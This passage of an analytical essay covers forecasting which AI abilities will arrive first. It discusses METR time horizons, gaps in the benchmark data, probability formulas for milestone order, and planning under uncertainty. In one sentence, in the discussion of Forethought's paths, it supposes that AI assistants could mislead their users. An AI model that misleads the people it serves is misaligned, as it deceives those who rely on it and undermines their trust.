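The 38 benchmarks cover text, code, mathematics, images, video, games and computer use, but none involves controlling a robot. In the closest ones, such as the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, a model answers questions about physical situations, which it could do well without being able to pick anything up. The general factor therefore provides no evidence about whether AI would master contest mathematics before laundry. The data also exclude the low success rate of robots on household tasks that Margondai and colleagues cite.

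Benchmarks also leave out many desk jobs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that existing benchmarks barely test the main skills of either.

The choice of models also favours finding a general factor. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A chess engine or a protein-folding network can be scored on very few of them, so the data contain almost no systems that excel at one task and can't do the others. Most AI breakthroughs before 2020 came from such systems, and an analysis that included them would have found a much weaker general factor.

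### Time horizons in different fields

METR's comparison covers more varied tasks, including driving. METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks by assuming that the odds of failure rise by a constant factor each time a task's length doubles. The factor is about 1.8 on METR's own software tasks, so a model that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete about 35 per cent of two-hour tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks.

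In 2025 the best models had time horizons of about 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, contest mathematics and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. They grew fastest on a mock mathematics contest, doubling about every three months. Horizons for operating a computer were much shorter but growing at a similar rate, so computer use was about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

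Many of the human times behind these figures are rough. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 questions. For one programming benchmark, he used his typical times from practising for job interviews. The driving figures come from drivers' reports of how far Tesla's system went before they had to take over, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. The estimate of 20 months therefore describes Tesla's system, not the best AI driving.

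Time horizons do not suit every field. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82 per cent of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67 per cent of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Length made so little difference that extending the trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR concluded that the measure probably doesn't apply to video.

A field that starts behind can still overtake another if it improves faster. If field A has a horizon of 100 minutes that doubles every six months, and field B has a horizon of 25 minutes that doubles every three, both reach 400 minutes after a year, and B is ahead from then on if the trends continue.

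| Horizon to reach | Months for A | Months for B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes | 6 | 9 |
| 400 minutes | 12 | 12 |
| 1,600 minutes | 24 | 18 |

A reaches every level below 400 minutes before B does, but B reaches every higher level first. Two forecasters who disagreed about which would come first could therefore both be right, if they had tasks of different lengths in mind.

In general, the time until one field overtakes another is

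(doublings behind) / (1/f − 1/s),

where f and s are the faster and slower doubling times. Suppose computer use is six doublings, or 64 times, behind software, and software doubles every four months. If computer use doubles every two months, it will catch up in two years. If it doubles every three months, it will take six years, and at three and a half months it will take fourteen. METR's estimates are not precise enough to distinguish between these cases, and it says that its figures for computer use are especially uncertain.

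Time horizons also may not double at a steady rate. In a sample of failures on one computer-use benchmark, more than 75 per cent involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the model had planned the right steps. Better clicking might therefore produce a sudden jump. But METR found a similar delay on a benchmark in which models read a web page's code instead of looking at the screen, so clicking may not be the main problem. METR does not know whether fields with short horizons will catch up or stagnate.

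Benchmarks may also make progress in every field look faster than it is, because most of their tasks are easy to score and therefore easy to train on, and because people may create benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress soon.

METR has since updated its software measurements. Combining old and new data, METR (2026) again found that horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019. In its current summary, METR expects horizons to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands across all economically valuable work.

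### Gaps in the public data

Costa (2026) planned to forecast milestone events in AI by relating models' abilities to their training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. After assembling the data, he judged that, without strong extra assumptions, the data could not show how abilities progress, so he published an audit of the data instead, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*.

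The audit covers 62 systems up to August 2026. Only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 systems with open weights have compute estimates, but none has a METR horizon. METR measured 26 of the 27 closed systems, but most of their developers do not disclose enough for anyone to estimate the compute. The gap is also growing, because no closed system from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate.

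Costa then checked how independent the measurements were. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 (73 per cent) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Any flaw in METR's tasks could affect all 52 in the same way, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 separate studies would be. Costa selected the systems and results himself and does not claim that they represent the whole field, so METR's share of results across the field could be higher or lower.

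Changes to a test can also look like changes in AI. METR revised its task suite in January 2026, and Costa compared the two versions using the seven systems in his data that had results from both. When a horizon doubled on the old version, it rose by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.6. Someone who joined the two series without adjusting them could conclude that software had sped up relative to other fields when only the test had changed.

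Costa does not conclude that forecasting is impossible. A forecaster can, for example, extend a trend by release date without knowing any model's training compute. The larger problem for predicting the order of breakthroughs is that METR's regular measurements mostly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Even if all 52 results are accurate, they provide little information about whether AI will improve faster at driving, nursing or housework.

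## How to forecast what comes first without a reliable rule

Benchmarks cover too few fields to rank every ability in advance, and no ordering rule fits the whole record. A forecaster can still estimate how likely a given order is by combining rough date forecasts with a judgement about how the dates are related. The calculations below are new unless attributed to a named work.

### Starting from ignorance

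A list of n milestones has n! possible orders, which is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Three milestones have six, ten have about 3.6 million, and the 32 in the 2016 survey have more than 10³⁵. With no information, a forecaster should treat every order as equally likely. Each of ten milestones then has a 10 per cent chance of coming first and an even chance of coming before any given one of the others.

Giving every task on a list an equal chance of coming first makes the forecast depend on how the list is written. If the list contains only laundry and the Putnam, folding has a 50 per cent chance of coming first. Splitting laundry into shirts, towels and trousers raises the chance that some folding task comes first to 75 per cent, although nothing about robots has changed. The three folding tasks would probably be solved at about the same time, so they should count as roughly one.

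Before doing any arithmetic, the forecaster can rule out impossible orders. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests asking whether one technology's existence makes it likely that another already exists. If nothing can meet milestone B without also meeting milestone A, then B can't come before A, which rules out half of all the orders. But that requirement has to follow from the wording of the milestones. In experiments by Emmy Liu's team, networks learned more than a quarter of composite skills before at least one of the components, so a task that looks like a prerequisite may not be one.

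### Adding rates

The forecast can next treat some milestones as more likely than others to come first. Suppose A, B and C arrive independently at constant rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 a year. At a rate of 0.3, A's chance of arriving in the next day is 0.3/365 for as long as it has not arrived, and the average wait is 1/0.3, or 3.3 years.

The chance that a milestone comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. The sum here is 0.6, so A comes first with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. After A arrives, B and C still have the same rates, because a constant rate doesn't change with time spent waiting. B then comes next with probability 0.2/0.3, or 2/3, so the probability of the full order A, B, C is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3.

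| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 33.3% |
| B, A, C | 25.0% |
| A, C, B | 16.7% |
| C, A, B | 10.0% |
| B, C, A | 8.3% |
| C, B, A | 6.7% |

*Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Kim, 2023) proves the general formula, which multiplies one such fraction for each place in the order. One group of successful horse-racing bettors uses the formula to turn the crowd's odds of winning into odds for the lower places, because the crowd judges each horse's chance of winning well but its chance of finishing third badly. Top poker players apply it to the order in which people leave a tournament, with each player's chips as the rate, though Diaconis and a co-author have disputed that use.

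A full sequence of milestones is very hard to predict. If ten milestones each had twice the rate of the next, a forecaster who knew those rates exactly and picked the most likely order would still be right only about once in 300 attempts. That is far better than the one in 3.6 million chance of a random guess, but forecasters will do more good by asking which milestone comes first, or which of two comes first.

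The formula can also be used without knowing the overall pace of AI. If all three rates double, to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, everything arrives sooner but every probability in the table stays the same. The probabilities also stay the same if the pace varies from year to year, as long as it changes all the rates by the same factor. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) shows that the formula is equivalent to a model that statisticians use for the time until an event such as a machine failure. In that model, each item's rate is a shared baseline, which may change over time, multiplied by a fixed number specific to that item. The baseline appears in both the numerator and the denominator of every fraction, so it cancels.

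Nagpal, writing about how people rank the answers of language models, warns that the method goes wrong when the ratio between two items' rates changes. With breakthroughs, that ratio can easily change. Suppose A has a constant rate of 0.2 a year, while B has a rate of zero for three years, until some missing part becomes available, and a rate of 1 a year after that. At the start, A has a 54 per cent chance of coming first. If A has still not arrived after three years, that chance drops to 17 per cent, so no single pair of fixed rates can give both probabilities.

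### Turning date forecasts into order forecasts

A forecaster can work out the order of milestones implied by the dates that researchers gave in the 2016 survey. Levermore lists the median number of years until each milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible.

| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | 0.63 |
| High-school history essay | 2 | 7 | 15 | 0.79 |
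| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 15 | 35 | 55 | 0.51 |

Constant rates fit these answers badly. A constant rate with a median of 35 years would give the Putnam milestone a 10 per cent chance within about five years, but the respondents gave it a 10 per cent chance within 15 years. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, fits these answers better. It rules out negative waits and allows a few very long ones.

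The last column of the table is the standard deviation of that bell curve. It equals the natural logarithm of the 90 per cent year divided by the 10 per cent year, divided by 2.56, which is the number of standard deviations between those two points on any bell curve. If the two dates are independent, the probability that A arrives before B is

Φ( ln(median of B / median of A) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²) ),

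where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its middle.

For laundry and the essay, the logarithm of 7/5.5 is 0.24 and the square root is 1.01. Their ratio is 0.24, and Φ(0.24) is 0.59, so the respondents' dates implied a 59 per cent chance that laundry would come first. For laundry and the Putnam, the figures are 1.85 and 0.81, which gives Φ(2.29), or 99 per cent.

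The respondents' dates implied almost even odds that AI would write good essays before it could fold laundry, so they shouldn't be faulted for getting that order wrong. They made a real error on the Putnam, because their dates implied only about a 1 per cent chance that AI would reach that milestone before laundry, and it did.

Most of that error came from mathematics. On the same curves, laundry had about a 15 per cent chance of still being out of reach in late 2026, which is unlikely but not shocking. The Putnam milestone had only about a 0.5 per cent chance of arriving by the start of 2026. People also noticed this pair because it was striking, and a list of 32 milestones contains 496 pairs. Even so, if each of the 32 milestones independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of arriving that early, there would be only a 15 per cent chance that at least one did.

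### What changes if the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes a particular curve, independent dates, and medians that can be taken literally. The table shows how changing each assumption affects the result.

| Assumption | Laundry before essay | Laundry before Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 59% | 99% |
| Medians from both forms of the question | 70% | 99% |
| Constant rates with the original medians | 56% | 86% |
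| Every spread twice as wide | 55% | 87% |
| Dates tend to be early or late together (correlation 0.5) | 63% | 99.9% |
| One tends to be early when the other is late (correlation −0.5) | 58% | 97% |
| One chance in five that the dates carry no information about order | 58% | 89% |

The second row uses medians from Grace and colleagues, who averaged over both ways of asking the question. Their medians are 5.6 years for laundry, 9.6 for the essay and 33.8 for the Putnam. This moves the essay's median more than two years later, so its early arrival becomes a moderate surprise instead of having had roughly a 50% chance, but the conclusion about the Putnam does not change.

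The choice of curve is a fairly minor concern. A lognormal has two adjustable numbers, so it cannot pass exactly through three points. Here it gives laundry an 83 per cent chance by year ten, while the respondents gave it 90. Earlier analysts of the surveys used curves with the same problem. When Adamczewski replaced those with flexible curves that match every answer exactly, the combined results hardly changed.

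The width of the curves is a bigger problem. The spreads above come from median answers, so they reflect a typical respondent's uncertainty but not the disagreement among respondents, which Adamczewski found to be large. In 2023, the middle half of answers about the chance of automating a shop assistant's job by 2043 ranged from 30 to 90 per cent. Including this disagreement would widen the curves and lower the 99 per cent figure.

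The last row of the table combines the survey's answer with complete ignorance, which gives either order a 50 per cent chance, so 99 per cent becomes 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 50, or 89 per cent. The weight on ignorance should be based on past results. If someone's forecasts on pairs of milestones average 90 per cent confidence but are right only 70 per cent of the time, ignorance should get half the weight. The 2016 respondents put 63 per cent of the scorable pairs in the right order, which is a reason to give ignorance substantial weight, though many of those pairs had nearly equal medians and nobody could have been confident about them.

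### Uncertain dates with a predictable order

Correlation matters so much that it deserves a model of its own. Write the logarithm of the time until milestone i as

log Tᵢ = dᵢ + s + eᵢ,

where dᵢ is the difficulty of the task, s is a shared term for how fast AI as a whole turns out to move, and eᵢ is whatever happens to that task alone. Subtracting one milestone from another gives

log T_A − log T_B = (d_A − d_B) + (e_A − e_B).

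The overall pace of AI progress cancels out when comparing the timing of two breakthroughs, so a forecaster who has no idea whether AI will advance quickly or slowly can still be nearly sure of their order.

Suppose A has a median of 5 years and B of 10. Suppose also that the shared term has a standard deviation of 1, so that dates are typically wrong by a factor of almost three, and that each task's own term has a standard deviation of 0.3, a factor of about 1.35. The dates are then almost useless, since the 80 per cent range is 1.3 to 19 years from now for A and 2.6 to 38 years for B. Yet A has a 95 per cent chance of coming first. Treating the two ranges as independent would put that chance at only 68 per cent.

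A strong general factor in benchmark scores suggests that the shared term is large for tasks done at a computer. It is less clear what other tasks share. Better language models speed up both mathematics and essay writing, but they may do much less for robots' hands. A forecaster can allow for this by assigning some of the shared uncertainty to groups, so that all desk tasks share one term with a standard deviation of 0.6 and all physical tasks share another. The ranges for the dates do not change. Two desk tasks with medians of 5 and 10 years still arrive in that order 95 per cent of the time, but the probability falls to 77 per cent if one of the tasks is physical.

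The mistake about laundry may have arisen because desk tasks as a group moved much faster than physical ones, which would shift every comparison between the two groups in the same direction. Respondents could have made this mistake even if they judged the relative difficulty of tasks within each group correctly. Forecasters should therefore be most careful when comparing fields that depend on different methods, data or equipment, which are often the comparisons people most want.

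### Why some surprise is likely

Suppose a forecaster lists 20 abilities that AI lacks and gives each a 5 per cent chance of arriving this year. If their arrivals are independent, the chance that none arrives is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, which leaves a 64 per cent chance that at least one does. If one does arrive, people will probably remember that the forecaster had called it unlikely.

The forecaster has done nothing wrong in that case. A fair way to test the forecasts is to count how many of the abilities arrive each year. On these numbers, an average of one should arrive each year, with three or more in about 8 per cent of years and four or more in fewer than 2 per cent. A year with four arrivals would suggest that the forecasts were too low or that the abilities had a common cause.

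When abilities share a common cause, surprises are rarer but larger. If the 20 abilities fall into four groups of five, and a new method delivers each group all at once, the chance of any arrival this year drops to 19 per cent, but any arrival brings five abilities together. Something similar happened in the year of ChatGPT, when one system met five of the survey's milestones. Forecasts that treated those five as independent would have missed both the long quiet period and the size of the jump.

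### Breakthroughs missing from the list

The breakthrough that comes first may not be on the list. A simple remedy is to add an entry for "something else" and give it a rate. If A, B and C have rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and everything unlisted has a combined rate of 0.2, then A's chance of being first falls from 50 per cent to 37.5, B's from 33 to 25 and C's from 17 to 12.5, which leaves A still three times as likely as C. The remaining 25 per cent is the chance that an unlisted breakthrough comes first.

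Past lists give some idea of how large the extra entry should be. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a 2016 table by Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, making images, programming and mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important nine years later. The researchers' survey of the same year includes question answering, programming and mathematics among its 32 milestones, but leaves out making pictures from a description and predicting the structure of proteins. Grace's team was trying to look decades ahead, while Ng was describing the technology of the day for business readers, so the comparison suggests that people can list future abilities when they set out to do so, though they will still miss some.

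Adding an entry keeps the relative odds of the others unchanged only if the new entry is a real competitor. If "something else" mostly means new uses of the language models that also drive A, it will tend to arrive with A and should share A's group term.

### What one arrival reveals about the next

If breakthroughs arrive independently at known rates, the arrival of one doesn't change the chances of the others. In practice nobody knows the rates, so an early breakthrough is evidence about them.

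A forecaster is comparing two language tasks, X and Y, with a robot task, Z. Language AI is either in a fast phase, in which each language task has a 40 per cent chance of being achieved within a year, or in a slow phase, in which each has a 10 per cent chance. The forecaster thinks the two phases are equally likely, so Y starts with a 25 per cent chance. Z has a 20 per cent chance in either phase.

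Suppose that after a year X has arrived and Y has not. The probability of that result is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, in the fast phase, and 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, in the slow one. The probability of being in the fast phase is now 0.24/0.33, or 73 per cent, and Y's chance for the coming year rises to 32 per cent. If neither X nor Y has arrived, the same calculation puts the probability of the fast phase at only 31 per cent. Y's chance then drops to 19 per cent, just below Z's, so a year without either breakthrough can also reverse the expected order.

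After a breakthrough, a forecaster should find out how the system achieved it before deciding how far to move the dates for other abilities. If a general model gained an ability that nobody had trained it for, many related abilities will probably follow soon. If a team collected data for that one task, as Karpathy believes somebody at OpenAI did with chess, the result is little evidence about when other abilities will arrive.

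In autumn 2026, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, superforecasters still put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at only 10 per cent. The Riemann proof followed ten weeks after the announcement. One event given a 10 per cent chance isn't enough to show that they had updated too little, but it is a reason to check whether they treated the two problems as separate.

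### Extrapolating abilities or reasoning from the task

Erdil contrasts two ways to estimate the medians and spreads that the model needs. One is to extend the trend in what AI can already do. The other is to reason from the task, considering how much computing the human brain uses for it, how much data exists, and how hard it is to check whether an attempt succeeded.

Erdil thinks extending trends is often more reliable than reasoning about the task itself when AI already has some minimal competence at it, but that such reasoning is much better when AI can do almost nothing. Scores near zero have no trend to extend. He mentions robotics, where a straight line through such scores might put success decades or centuries away.

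Erdil complains that people who extrapolate expect more of whatever AI is currently doing. In 2013, Frey and Osborne assumed that programmers would have to specify every procedure. Later in the decade, when most successful systems classified or predicted things, economists described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. That description became outdated when models began generating text and images, and Erdil expects the same to happen to the label "generative AI".

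Erdil's main current example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise output by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20 per cent of American work, measured by wages, that language models could affect. He assumes that 23 per cent of this would be worth automating, or 4.6 per cent of all work, and that automation would cut the cost of that work by about 15 per cent. Multiplying the last two figures gives the 0.7 per cent. Erdil accepts this as reasonable for a somewhat better language model, but objects that it leaves out tasks that AI will learn to do during the ten years.

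Reasoning from the task also has weaknesses. Erdil compares AI with the brain, as he did in his essay on Moravec's paradox, and concludes that for most tasks AI companies have enough computing and data and lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that they are equally likely to find it at each power of ten between the computing that AI research has used so far, perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, his ceiling for what evolution could have used. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a 16 to 20 per cent chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says that the true figure should be higher because engineers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

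That estimate covers all tasks at once. In the notation above, it is a forecast of s, which cancels when the question is which task comes first. To predict the order, Erdil also has to judge where AI has the most data and the smallest disadvantage in algorithms. On that basis, he argued in March 2025 that scientific work was more exposed to AI than economists thought, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 support him. But his judgement rests on the same evolutionary reasoning that would have led us to expect object recognition to come late.

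Erdil also chose cases in which extrapolation failed. In the tournaments, individual forecasters could not beat a formula that extended the current trend, and Kurzweil's extrapolation of chess ratings worked well. Those successes were mostly on measures that were already changing, where Erdil would expect extrapolation to work.

A forecaster can use both trend extension and reasoning from the task, and let the choice of method set the spread as well as the median. Suppose AI scores 30 per cent on a test for task A, and the trend suggests two years, with a spread of 0.4. On task B it scores zero, and reasoning from the task suggests six years, with a spread of 1.2. Task A then has an 81 per cent chance of coming first, and task B has a 19 per cent chance. Someone who only extended trends would have left out task B, because AI cannot do it at all today.

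### Preparing for several orders

In an essay, Forethought asks which large effect of AI will come first, and argues that the answer matters for planning at least as much as the date of human-level AI. It compares three paths.

On the first path, AI changes little until a breakthrough lets it speed up its own development very quickly, so extremely capable systems appear in a world much like today's. Forethought thinks that preparing to automate safety research would be especially important on this path, and that preparing for a coordinated slowdown may also be worth trying. On the second, AI drives growth across many industries before it speeds up its own development in this way. By then, governments may be struggling to keep up and different people may hold power, but political will for ambitious plans may also be greater. On the third, AI first changes how people find information, make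 decisions and coordinate. Large-scale cooperation might become easier, and anyone planning for it should also guard against AI assistants that mislead their users.

These are effects on society, so they may not occur in the same order as AI gains the underlying abilities. If an ability spreads slowly, its effects can come after those of an ability that AI gained later.

Forethought does not claim to know which path is most likely, but it sees only a weak case for concentrating on the first path. It argues that existing systems already seem close to powering other large changes, and that technology rarely advances in big jumps. It also gives a reason to work on whatever comes early, which is that only people living now can shape the first change, while later changes can be left to people who will have more help from AI.

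Whether to specialise depends on how good the forecast of the order is. Suppose a plan built for one path is worth 10 if that path occurs and 2 if another does, while a general plan is worth 6 on any path. If the favoured path has probability p, the specialised plan has an expected value of 2 + 8p, which exceeds 6 only if p is above 50 per cent. If there are three possible paths, with chances of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the general plan is better. Research that raises the 40 to 48 doesn't change the choice, but research that raises it to 60 makes the specialised plan better, with an expected value of 6.8. Better forecasts of order are therefore valuable only if they can change which plan somebody chooses, and Forethought's argument assumes that they can. Given how weakly past forecasts predicted order, general plans will often be the safer choice.

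People can also change the order. If better tools for forecasting and coordination would help the world handle more powerful AI, Forethought suggests investing in those tools so that they come sooner. This makes forecasting harder, since a funder who acts on a prediction may change the rates it was based on. But someone who cannot predict the order can still try to bring about the one they know would be better.

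### Adapting afterwards

Narayanan, writing for AI as Normal Technology, recommends preparing for technology already known to be coming instead of trying to predict breakthroughs. He thinks a breakthrough could come tomorrow in reasoning, though he doubts it will, or in robotics, though others doubt that. Neither would need an emergency response, in his view, because new technology spreads slowly. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity, and self-driving cars were on public roads for more than 15 years before most policymakers took an interest.

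This is sensible advice for forecasting job losses and anything else that requires millions of people to buy, trust and reorganise around a product. Past forecasts support it, since they have tended to overestimate how quickly people would use AI while underestimating what it could do.

This approach still relies on a forecast. Instead of predicting which ability comes next, it predicts that every ability will spread slowly, and that may be wrong. The footnotes to Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, the newsletter version of the same essay, list reasons for doubt, although they were published before Narayanan's essay. About a billion people were using chatbots every week three years after ChatGPT's release. Smartphones, navigation apps and automatic translation each went from rare to common in less than a decade. Companies can add a new ability to software that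 people already have, as email providers did with spam filters. Some technologies also affect everyone through a few users. Satellite data, for example, improves weather forecasts for people who never look at the data.

Most of these examples still leave several years to react. The last point is more serious, because the few users of a dangerous ability could be attackers, and slow adoption would not protect their victims.

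Narayanan says that governments wasted the years they had to prepare for self-driving cars and are now considering bans. If governments usually waste that time, slow adoption helps less than he hopes. He could fairly reply that they would also have failed to act on a good forecast.

The disagreement is easier to settle case by case, by comparing how long a response takes with how much warning a demonstration gives. If a law takes three years to pass and a technology takes ten to spread, a government can wait until it sees a working system. If engineers need 18 months to build a safeguard, and attackers could use an ability six months after it becomes feasible, the engineers have to start a year before anyone can know that it is feasible, so they need a forecast to decide when to start.

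A forecast of which breakthrough will come first matters most when an organisation lacks the money or staff to prepare for everything. Even then, the most likely breakthrough may not deserve attention first. Suppose one ability has a 30 per cent chance of arriving this year and would do $1 million of damage to people who were unprepared, and another has a 10 per cent chance and would do $5 million. The expected losses are $300,000 and $500,000. If the safeguards cost the same and work equally well, the organisation should build those for the second ability first, even though the first will probably arrive sooner.
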